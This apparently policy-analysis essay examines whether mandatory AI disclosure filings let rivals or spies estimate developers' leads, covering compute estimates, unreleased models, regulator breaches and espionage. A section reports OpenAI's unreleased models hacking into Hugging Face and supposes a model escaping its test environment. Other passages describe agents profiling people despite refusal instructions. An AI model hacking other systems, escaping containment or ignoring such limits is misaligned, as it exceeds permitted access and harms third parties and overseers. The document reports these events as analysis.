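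This would take about 10^30 questions for a database of only 100 people. A more practical version requires a number of questions roughly proportional to the number of people, but the answers must be more accurate, with an error well below the square root of the number of people (well below 100 for a database of 10,000). The US Census Bureau showed in 2018 that the danger was real by reconstructing records from its own statistics. This led it to adopt differential privacy, a stronger protection, for the 2020 census.

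Under differential privacy, the publisher adds random noise to its results to limit how much they can reveal about any one person. Changing that person's data can make a given result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy but less accurate statistics.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves that the privacy losses from independent releases add up. If ten releases each have an ε of 0.1, their combined ε is at most 1. Each release can multiply the odds an observer assigns to a claim about one person's data by at most 1.11, and all ten together by at most 2.72. Simple addition gives the worst case, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives a tighter limit for publishers who accept a small probability of exceeding it. The guarantee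 holds even if the publishers do not coordinate, whereas the hospitals would have had to compare their tables.

The same mechanism applies to AI disclosures, but the numerical results do not carry over. The database attacks recover many people's secrets from many answers, whereas a developer's lead is one quantity to which only a few filings are relevant. The square-root condition is meaningless for a single secret, and the 60% figure does not indicate the chance that an observer could work out a developer's lead. A few filings can still expose a single secret, as when two of B's notices narrowed a date to five days, but how closely they narrow it depends on the particular filings rather than on a general theorem.

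Two other differences favour the developer. Dinur and Nissim's attacker chooses the questions, while an observer of AI filings is limited to what the law requires developers to disclose, most of which is confidential. A developer's lead also changes as companies train new models, so a precise estimate of it can be out of date within months, whereas a past diagnosis stays true.

Differential privacy is hard to apply to a single developer. A health researcher can learn the average for thousands of patients while noise hides each individual, but a regulator supervising one company needs facts about that company. Noise large enough to hide a training date from a rival would also hide it from the regulator, unless the regulator received a more accurate version.

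## How accurately have outsiders estimated developers' positions so far?

Outsiders can judge fairly well how capable released models are, because anybody can test them. They have been much less accurate about the compute behind those models, and they usually learn about unreleased models only when a developer chooses to mention them. AI disclosure laws have so far contributed almost nothing to these estimates.

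### Training compute

Developers rarely publish how much compute a model took, so outsiders calculate it from other facts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group fills in unreported figures for compute, model size and the amount of training data in its database of notable models.

Even a developer's own statement about cost can leave a wide range of compute estimates. In early 2025 Anthropic told a writer that its Sonnet 3.7 model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025). Suppose training cost $30 million and each chip cost $4 an hour. Anthropic would have bought 7.5 million chip-hours, and at 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the total is 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If it spent $60 million at $2 an hour, on chips running at 5 × 10^14, the total is 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The second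 estimate is nearly seven times the first, and the two fall on opposite sides of the European threshold.

By late 2026, many people assumed that training a frontier model took far more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its database to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and had projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

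Four days later, Kaplan wrote that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 FLOP and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that many had taken considerably less, 机器之心 reports. Epoch AI's projection covers every company, so these statements don't refute it. But Sacks's figure is more than ten times too high for any Claude model below the threshold.

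Kaplan did not give a figure for any single model, so outsiders can work out only a minimum error. One estimate is detailed enough to check. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and he showed some of his working in a reply to backslashN. He reasoned partly from the economics of serving customers, since a larger model costs more to run and therefore earns less at a given price. That suggested about 650 billion active parameters. He also assumed that Anthropic had used 120 tokens of training text for each one. With the usual six operations per active parameter per token, these inputs give:

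6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After Anthropic's statement, Nesov cut the model to 450 billion active parameters and the text to 60 tokens for each:

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

To keep the economics plausible, he also had to assume that Anthropic's chips run at around 40% of their peak when serving customers, instead of 60% to 70%. He now thinks the Opus 4 models are probably among those below the threshold. If they are, his first estimate was at least three times too high. If his new estimate is right, the first was about four times too high.

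Nesov made this revision in response to a single coarse statement, without new evidence about prices or chips. He changed several assumptions at once and cannot tell which of them had been wrong. The statement also led him to lower his forecast for the large pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 to perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, although Anthropic had said nothing about that run's size. An observer can therefore learn something about an unreleased model from a vague remark about released ones.

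The episode suggests that compute is an unreliable marker of a lead. Anthropic's better algorithms made up for the compute it did not use, so an outsider who overestimated its compute and guessed its capability from that could have come closer to the truth than one who guessed from the correct figure. The overestimate would have offset the error of ignoring the algorithms. There is no reason to expect the same for a company with worse algorithms.

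More efficient training also affects which models the laws cover. Nesov guesses that training methods introduced during 2026 achieve the same result with about a third of the compute. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company with those methods could match it with 10^26, right at the American threshold. After another such improvement, a model that matched it would fall well below the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, according to 机器之心. Sacks objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the richest ones. A lower threshold would bring more frontier models under the law, but a rival would learn even less about who is ahead from the fact that a model had passed it.

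### Gaps between released models

Estimates that start from test scores are more reliable because other people can repeat the tests. The published lags for open-weight models range from Raschka's 93 days to the six to seven months that Barry found for Epoch AI on cybersecurity. These estimates differ partly because they measure different skills, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong.

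The estimated lag is uncertain even for a single skill. Companies release models at intervals, so a small error in Kimi's score could match it with a different Claude model and change the lag by weeks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization changed the method behind its capability index to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. This helps an observer judge whether a lead of a few points is real, but not whether either company has something better that it has not released.

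Developers' precise figures can be harder to use than outsiders' rough ones. Anthropic based its in-house capability index on Epoch AI's method and added many private tests. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of material on Claude Mythos Preview, the internal and external data overlap too little for Anthropic's scores to be compared directly with the public index.

Pretraining losses are also hard to compare across developers. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's had 0.732. Although both figures are exact, a rival couldn't tell from the gap between them whether Anthropic is ahead. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

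The trend within one company is more informative. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration. The uncertainty is large because they had only 13 published models to work with. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times and that the general capability index did not speed up as much. Mowshowitz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text set aside for the measurement.

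### Chips and data centres

Data centres are easier for outsiders to find than training runs. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

Only a very large error would change the conclusion. Even if Epoch AI's estimates were half the true capacity of the Chinese site and one and a half times the true capacity of the American one, Colossus 2 would still have almost five times the capacity of the Chinese site. This is good evidence for a government that wants to know which country has the larger sites.

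Data center ownership is poor evidence of which company is ahead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs from cloud companies. An observer who attributes each building to its owner will therefore badly misjudge how much compute some developers use. In a separate article on the leading developers' shares of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at about a tenth or somewhat more at the end of 2025, and called these estimates more tentative than its standard data work.

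A developer's total number of chips also reveals little about any one model. Nesov's revised estimate for an Opus model corresponds to about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By Epoch AI's count, the chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone had the computing power of 2 million H100s. A training run can thus use a small share of a large company's chips, and outsiders cannot tell from a chip count when the run began.

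### How much AI speeds up research

The most consequential estimate, and the hardest to check, is that AI was already speeding up research at one developer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it as the main evidence in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026. All the contributors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

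No published figure exists to check that estimate against. METR had come closest to producing one five days earlier, after Anthropic gave it inside access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..."

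METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been important and to describe some of what they covered, and readers began guessing at the rest. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. Anthropic published those losses a few days after Mowshowitz's article appeared, though it is not known whether METR had relied on them.

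A rival with the full report could not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

Other outsiders have tried to rank the companies instead. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. It bases this ranking on the quality of each company's models and how well its staff use them. But it adds that most people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models, which would make the ranking less informative about Google's position. Such a guess might get the order right, but a rival cannot use it to work out how quickly a lead is growing.

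### Which inputs the law required

Few of these estimates would change if the AI disclosure laws did not exist.

| Estimate | Main inputs | Did a law require any of them? | The estimate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's compute for Opus 4 | Chip speeds, the economics of serving customers, and later Anthropic's statement | No | Unchanged |
| Raschka's 93-day lag | Test scores and release dates | California requires a release date in transparency reports, but launch announcements also give it | Unchanged |
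| Barry's six to seven months for cybersecurity | Test scores | No | Unchanged |
| Epoch AI's data-centre comparison | Physical evidence and public records about each site | Not an AI law, but planning and environmental rules can require permits | Probably less certain |
| AI Futures Project's research speed-up | Evidence about one developer's research | No AI law requires developers to publish a speed-up | Probably unchanged |
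| Cotra and Denain's trend in OpenAI's loss | Losses that OpenAI published | No | Unchanged |

The main exception concerns older laws. A data centre may need a permit for its buildings, power supply or generators, and the application can state how much power the site will use. Without the application, an observer could still estimate power from satellite images of cooling equipment, but with a wider margin of error. Securities law also helps, because it requires listed chip makers and cloud companies to report their revenue and capital spending to investors.

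Voluntary disclosures have mattered far more than either. Without OpenAI's loss figures, METR would have had no trend to analyse, and without Anthropic's statement, Nesov would probably still believe his original estimate.

This is only weak evidence that the AI laws will remain harmless, because the laws are very new and most of the sensitive filings are confidential. Published estimates were made without those filings, and an intelligence service that obtained the filings might make better ones.

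### What public evidence missed

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models during those weeks missed a model that its staff already credited with a large productivity gain. California's law, the only American one then in force, did not require Anthropic to publish the date internal use began.

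Anthropic's figures from December show the same gap more precisely. 机器之心 lists three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on Anthropic's in-house capability index. Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4. Anthropic therefore had a model in September that scored higher than the best one customers could use at the start of December.

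The November model leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points. Between August and November the internal models improved by 10.5 points, or about 3.5 points a month, so 6.9 points represents roughly two months of progress. An outsider who looked only at public models would have placed Anthropic about two months behind its real position. This estimate is rough because it rests on three models and a single index, but it is broadly in line with the six weeks for Mythos Preview.

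Unreleased models can change published lags considerably. The 93-day lag between Anthropic's model and Moonshot's Kimi, which matched it, would become 135 days if Anthropic had used its model for six weeks before releasing it. Moonshot may also have had a better model than the one it released, which would shorten the lag.

A careful rival would allow for unreleased models. Anthropic has recently held models back for about six weeks to two months, so the rival could add that much to every estimate. It would then learn very little from a filing that confirmed the usual delay. A filing would be valuable if it revealed an exception, such as a model that staff had been using for six months.

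### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face allows the best available comparison between voluntary and mandatory disclosure, because the same event could in principle have triggered both. The public learned from OpenAI's own announcement that its unreleased models were responsible.

The public learned nothing from the mandatory reports. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's notice to the EU was confidential and that California's law did not cover the hack. New York's law was not yet in effect. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower law now in force, and State Senator Scott Wiener told Pho that this had been a mistake.

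A rival reading only public sources would therefore have made the same estimate if OpenAI had never made its European filing. The AI Office may have learned more than the public did, but only someone with access to the filing could use its details to help date a training run.

Developers may not always volunteer such information. In this case, the models had broken into another company, which had its own reasons to investigate and could have disclosed the break-in first. If a model had escaped its test environment but stayed within OpenAI's own network, OpenAI would have had much more choice about whether to tell anyone, and a mandatory report might have been the only record outside OpenAI.

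### AI agents make combination cheaper

Most of these reconstructions have depended on a few people with unusual expertise and a lot of patience. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that AI agents can now do much of the collecting and combining of information.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that assembles a profile of a person from public sources. The researchers recruited 30 consenting first authors of papers at a computer science conference and gave the agent only each person's name and main affiliation. The agent searches the web, discards results that look irrelevant or repetitive, and reads the promising pages. It then adds new facts to the profile, corrects or deletes old ones, and uses what it has found to write the next searches. People checked every fact it reported.

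Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of which were correct, in about 21 minutes and for less than $3. Human experts found 15 facts, all correct, in about 18 minutes. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent found 70 facts with 92% accuracy in about five minutes, but the model refused to cooperate in 30% of cases.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 volunteers from a wider range of backgrounds, who checked the facts about themselves. The agent found an average of 68 correct facts per person, with 92% accuracy. In one case it combined location tags, social media post dates and restaurant prices to infer a participant's weekly commute, where the family home was and a likely income bracket. No single source contained these facts, so this was an example of the mosaic effect. Instructions to refuse such work almost never stopped the models.

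An estimate of a lead is less reliable than the 93% figure suggests. If it depends on five separate facts, each with a 93% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, all five are correct only about 70% of the time. A single wrong date can also throw off the estimate, even if a dozen irrelevant details are correct. An agent could do most of the searching, but an analyst would still have to check the few facts the estimate depends on.

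The adversary in *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) has much less information. An AI agent answers a chain of questions for a company, using both private documents and the public web. The adversary sees only the agent's web searches, in order, and tries to work out what the private documents contain. In one example, a fictional grocer's agent searches twice for information about the company's growth in online traffic in 2020, then searches for something connected with the figure 15%. No single search reveals that traffic grew by 15%, but an adversary who sees all three can infer it.

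Gurung and colleagues created 1,001 such chains and tested six open-weight models as the company's agent. When the agent was the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the adversary recovered private information, at least in part, from 34.0% of the chains. Training the agent only to answer more questions correctly raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but the agent also searched more often, and leakage rose to 51.8%. When the training also penalised leaks, the success rate was 58.1% and leakage fell to 6.5%. The agent still searched more often than the original model, but it named the company and quoted percentages much less often.

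The comparison between adversaries is more relevant to AI disclosures. On the same 100 test chains, the model StepFun-3.5-Flash detected leaks in 38.3% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 detected them in 52.0%. The same kind of agent produced the searches, so the more capable model apparently extracted more from similar evidence. If that holds for filings, a disclosure that a regulator judges safe against today's analysts might not be safe against next year's models.

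But each model judged its own guesses, so Opus's results may partly reflect more generous judging. Gurung and colleagues did not have people check the leakage labels. They also gave the adversary every search in an uninterrupted sequence, whereas an observer of AI developers sees scattered documents months apart, mixed with much irrelevant material.

In both experiments, the information was already present somewhere in what the adversary could see. An agent cannot find the date of a training run in public documents that contain no trace of it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that combining information is getting easier, but much weaker evidence that the available information is enough to determine a developer's lead.

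### A test of marginal information

No published study has tested whether an observer can work out a developer's lead from filings under the European, Californian, New York and Chinese rules. Such a test would be fairly easy to design, because developers have begun to publish figures that could be used to check the observer's estimates.

Researchers could ask analysts to estimate the score of the best unreleased model Anthropic had on 31 August 2026, using only evidence available at the time. According to Kaplan's figures, the answer is 175.8. Researchers could also ask when staff began using the model or when its training ended, if Anthropic agreed to supply those dates afterwards.

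They would divide the analysts at random into four groups:

1. The first would receive voluntary statements, news reports and tests of released models.
2. The second would also receive the public documents that the laws require, such as frameworks and transparency reports.
3. The third would receive everything the second group had, together with the confidential filings.
4. The fourth would receive the second group's evidence and several copies of one confidential filing, reworded as if different offices had received them.

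The difference between the first two groups measures what the public documents add. The third group shows how much more an observer could learn by obtaining the confidential documents. The fourth tests whether analysts mistake repetition for confirmation, which would make them more confident but no more accurate.

Each analyst should give a range or a set of probabilities, not just a best guess. Suppose the first group gives the correct week an average probability of 10% and the third group gives it 40%. The filings have then quadrupled the probability that analysts assign to the correct answer, a gain of two bits. Filings that raise it only from 10% to 11% add almost no information, even if they look sensitive.

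AI agents could repeat the test hundreds of times, but the researchers would have to use models whose training ended before the chosen date and disconnect them from the live web, so that the agents couldn't already know the answer or look it up. Repetition would not solve the shortage of developers, because a hundred agents studying one Anthropic model still provide evidence about only that model. The test should therefore cover several models from each company and several dates.

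The main practical obstacle is getting access to the confidential filings. Regulators could not give them to outside researchers, and a developer would have little reason to publish them. An evaluator that has already worked inside a company, as METR has at Anthropic, could run the test there and publish only the scores. Or a developer could write realistic filings about an old model whose details no longer matter commercially.

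The first two groups can already be compared. California's public documents have been accumulating since January 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have now published figures for models that were secret when those documents appeared.

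## Could an intelligence service obtain the confidential filings?

An American intelligence agency could probably obtain some of the confidential filings lawfully. A foreign service would usually have to steal them, and past breaches of government systems suggest this is a realistic threat. But a service capable of this could often break into the developer's systems instead and learn more.

The confidential filings matter most because public evidence is weakest on unreleased models. Internal-use summaries may describe such models, and the forecasts sent to the EU's AI Office may indicate when the next one is due. *Under the Radar* (2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group allied with the Trump administration, reports that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Anthropic's figures implied a similar gap in December.

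Even a complete set of stolen filings would not cover every developer. The institute cites Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which had not released a model by mid-2026. Without a product, it presumably earns well under $500 million a year, in which case it would not have to file an internal-use summary with California or New York.

### What the confidentiality clauses allow

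The table compares California's clauses, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, with New York's, as published on the State Senate's website, and with the AI Act's *Article 78*.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access inside the office** | Internal-use summaries only for staff with a specific need to know | Internal-use summaries only for staff authorised to know | Everyone who applies the Act must respect confidentiality |
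| **What officials may pass on** | Incident reports and whistleblower reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Confidential information in general |
| **Recipients** | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | National authorities, and foreign regulators bound by a confidentiality arrangement |
| **Security risks of passing it on** | Officials must "strongly consider" them | The office "may consider" them | Officials must protect trade secrets and national security interests |
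| **State public-records law** | Filings exempt | Filings exempt | Not applicable |
| **Deletion** | None specified | None specified | As soon as the authority no longer needs the data |

California's list most naturally means that internal-use summaries stay with the Office of Emergency Services. But the law does not expressly forbid sending them elsewhere, and a federal official might claim a specific need to know. Whistleblower reports could also contain lead information. An employee's complaint about an unreleased model may be more candid than the company's own summary, and California may send the complaint to the federal government.

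New York's office has much more discretion. It can pass on an internal-use summary without considering the risk to national security or to the developer's trade secrets. A developer that writes one summary for both states therefore gets only the weaker protection, because New York can share the text with another agency even if California withholds it. New York exempts the transmitted copy from its own public-records law, but a federal agency that received it would have to rely on FOIA's exemptions to keep it from the public.

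Both states may also accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of their own. A developer that switched to such a scheme would not have to send its incident reports to California, but it would have to send them to the federal authorities and New York at the same time, so two offices would still hold each report.

Article 78 is stricter about what authorities may collect and keep. They may request only strictly necessary data, although this may not limit what a developer sends unasked under the code of practice. Before disclosing information that a national authority shared in confidence, officials must consult that authority but not the developer. The Act protects European police forces better than it protects AI companies, because when a police force develops its own high-risk AI system, the technical documentation stays on its premises and only inspectors with security clearance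 may read it.

China's security bodies have direct powers over data held in the country. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security bodies seek data to protect national security or investigate crimes. A Chinese service therefore has little need to steal a Chinese developer's filings. It could learn much less about American developers through these powers, because they probably file little or nothing in China, though the powers would extend to a contractor there that held an American developer's data.

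### The federal review

The American government has itself also begun to collect information about unreleased models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

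This access could be more useful to a spy than any written summary, because the spy could test the unreleased model directly and compare it with a rival's model.

The order calls for safeguards on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk but leaves the details to a framework. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under FOIA, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Outsiders cannot judge how well the agencies protect what developers give them, though there may be good reasons not to publish security arrangements in full.

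Outsiders also can't tell how many organisations learn about a model early. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the lead in the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that there are no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners. In July, Whitford's *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between the civilian and intelligence agencies that assess models. If this persists, several agencies may keep separate files on the same model.

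The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It adds that developers who take part may face more probing questions about architecture and training data. Their answers could be more sensitive than anything California's internal-use summary must contain.

The review may still miss the models that matter most for a lead. The America First Policy Institute argues that the access period applies only to models that a developer plans to release, so a model for internal use could escape it. One of the institute's remedies is a regular report, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury and other offices. It would cover each company's best undisclosed models, with their test scores and the computing power devoted to running them. This would close a gap in oversight, but it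 would also create a much better source of information about a lead than any existing American filing.

Private evaluators hold comparable information. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR has therefore seen evidence about four developers' unreleased models, and the protection of that evidence depends largely on METR's security and its agreements with the companies.

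### What happened when hackers reached regulators

In 2016 a hacker broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC (2019) alleged that Oleksandr Ieremenko got around the login controls and took "test files", which companies could submit in advance to check that the system would accept their real filings. Some companies had chosen to include quarterly results that they had not yet announced. Traders who received the files traded before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million.

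The theft covered thousands of filings, according to *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in New Jersey. The theft is strong evidence that confidential filings can be valuable enough to steal and use, even when the information is about to become public. An earnings figure loses its trading value once the company announces it, but the start date of a training run can stay useful for months.

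The SEC also alleges that Ieremenko had earlier hacked newswire services, which held companies' announcements before publication. When the same information is stored in several places, a thief can try the one that is easiest to break into.

The outcome of another breach is much less certain. In January 2024 an intruder used a remote-access device made by Ivanti to get into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, in which chemical plants had reported their hazardous stocks, vulnerabilities and security plans. On 19 January, four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered federal agencies to fix flaws in this type of device.

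CISA (2024) told the affected companies that its investigation had found no evidence of stolen data. The intruder had repeatedly used a hidden program on the Ivanti device but had apparently gone no further, and all the data in the tool was encrypted. But CISA had earlier told Congress, in a notice attached to a letter from Grassley (2025), that it had found copies of the encryption keys inside the tool's environment, although it said the intruder could not have seen them. It added that the system was so outdated that it could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence".

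By late April 2024, CISA had not identified the intruder and knew of no misuse of the data. The tool held personal details of 506,191 people whom plants had submitted for vetting. The notice said much of the other material may already have been public, so a successful theft might have revealed little that was new. After a similar breach at an AI regulator, a developer might never find out whether a rival government had read its filings.

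The case also shows the value of the EU's deletion rule. CISA had stopped collecting the data in July 2023, but six months later the tool still held submissions dating back to 2007. Even old notices about training runs, taken as a series, would help a service estimate how early a developer usually files.

The breach most similar to espionage against an AI regulator happened at the Treasury. On 8 December 2024 the department learned that hackers had stolen a security key from BeyondTrust, a software supplier, according to OPB's *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024). The Treasury blamed Chinese hackers, but China denied involvement. The hackers also breached the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, according to three American officials cited in Lyngaas's *Chinese hackers breached US government office that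 assesses foreign investments*. They were in the Treasury's unclassified system, so the breach is weak evidence about the security of the NSA's classified tests and more relevant to filings that a civilian office keeps on an ordinary network.

Two of the three agencies that lead the new AI review have therefore suffered serious breaches since the start of 2024.

### Several holders and a shared flaw

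These cases do not provide a yearly rate, because some breaches go undetected and regulators that nobody has breached rarely make the news. An invented figure can still show how the risk adds up. Suppose the AI Office, the two state offices and the federal review each have a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98^4 = 7.8%

The chance of at least one breach over five years would be about 33%. But a mosaic usually needs filings from more than one place, and the chance of at least two breaches in the same year is only 0.23%.

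Breaches at different offices are probably not independent, because different offices buy the same software. In January 2024, the flaws in Ivanti's devices let intruders into another CISA system as well as the chemical tool. In early 2026, attackers used flaws in a different Ivanti product to reach staff details at the Dutch data protection authority, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Governments Breached in Zero-Day Attacks Targeting Ivanti*. The Dutch Council for the Judiciary suffered a similar breach.

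Around the same time, an intrusion at the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, may have exposed staff names and mobile numbers. Computing's *European Commission breached* reports that the Commission did not explain how the attackers got in, so the link to Ivanti is plausible but unconfirmed. Nothing suggests that the attackers reached any AI filings.

Now suppose about half of each office's 2% risk comes from one flaw that would expose all four at once, and the other half remains independent.

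| Source of the risk | Breach of at least one office | Breach of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely independent | 7.8% | 0.23% |
| Half from a shared flaw | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Entirely from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% |

Compared with separate flaws, a flaw shared across offices makes it less likely that at least one filing leaks in a given year, but much more likely that several leak together. Joint leaks worsen the mosaic effect because the thief can combine the filings. A determined intelligence service would also make joint leaks more likely by targeting every office that holds a file on the same developer.

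Counting offices can also mislead because some filings reveal far more than others. Suppose a thief would learn three bits of information about the date of a developer's next model from the AI Office's file, and half a bit from each of two state summaries. If each office has a 2% yearly risk of theft, the expected yearly loss is 0.06 bits from the AI Office and 0.02 bits from the two states combined. Halving the AI Office's risk would then reduce the expected loss more than eliminating the risk at both state offices. The bit values are invented, but the AI Office does receive forecasts and six-month plans that the states do not require.

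### Easier ways to learn the same thing

A developer's own computers contain everything in its filings and much more. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) argues that disclosure rules should be judged against the exposure that already exists on those computers. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

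Thieves have already taken valuable material from the AI industry. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage after he copied large amounts of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

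Of these, the OpenAI breach is the most relevant to a lead. Staff routinely discuss schedules in internal messages, so an intruder who can read them might learn when a training run began without looking for a formal document. An intelligence service could also learn this by recruiting an employee. Toner points out that important research secrets can fit in a sentence or two and often move between companies in researchers' heads, and a training date is even shorter.

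An intelligence service could also gather information by intercepting conversations. OPB reports that a Chinese hacking campaign called Salt Typhoon let Beijing read the messages and listen to the calls of an unknown number of Americans. By the end of 2024, it had affected nine telecommunications companies. It is not known whether anyone used that access against AI researchers.

An intelligence service can sometimes learn the kind of information in these filings without espionage. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Anthropic's Mythos 5 finished training in late June 2026, which is very close to what a competitor would hope to find in a confidential filing. The institute also quotes a reportedly leaked letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic about export controls, so official correspondence can reach the public without a hack.

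In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a more capable model and uses the answers to train its own. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that looked like attempts to do this. Distillation can help a company catch up, but how much is unclear, and Toner doubts it is the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones.

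Distillation is a poor way to learn how large a developer's lead is. Someone who questions a released model can learn what it can do but not when its training ended, and normally can't question an unreleased model at all. A rival with limited resources may still choose distillation over stealing the filings if it would rather improve its own model than find out exactly how far behind it is.

Toner also argues that the information governments most need overlaps little with trade secrets. This is persuasive for test results and safety plans, which do not explain how to build a model. It is less persuasive for data on internal AI use and progress towards automating AI research, which Toner lists as useful disclosures, because such data would help a rival judge whether a developer's lead is growing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give regulators these details in confidence if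 publishing them could intensify a race. Confidential filing protects the details from ordinary competitors but makes the regulator's files more attractive to an intelligence service.

### How much the filings would add

The value of stolen filings depends on how much a service can already learn by other means. Suppose it has a 30% chance each year of learning about a developer's best unreleased model from an employee, a hack or a leak. Suppose also that a breach of any of the four offices would reveal the model, and that these breaches are independent of the other sources. The invented 7.8% chance of a breach then raises the service's chance of learning about the model to 35.4%.

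If the other sources alone gave an intelligence service an 80% chance, the filings would raise this only to 81.6%. But if the developer's security were so good that the other sources gave only a 5% chance, the filings would more than double it, to 12.4%. As developers improve their security, the regulators' security will matter more.

These figures probably overstate how much the filings contribute. A breach does not always give the intruder readable documents, as in the case of the chemical tool. California and New York also let a developer write an internal-use summary without naming the model or saying when it was first used. A thief might obtain both states' summaries and learn only that staff use some advanced model for research, which most competitors already assume.

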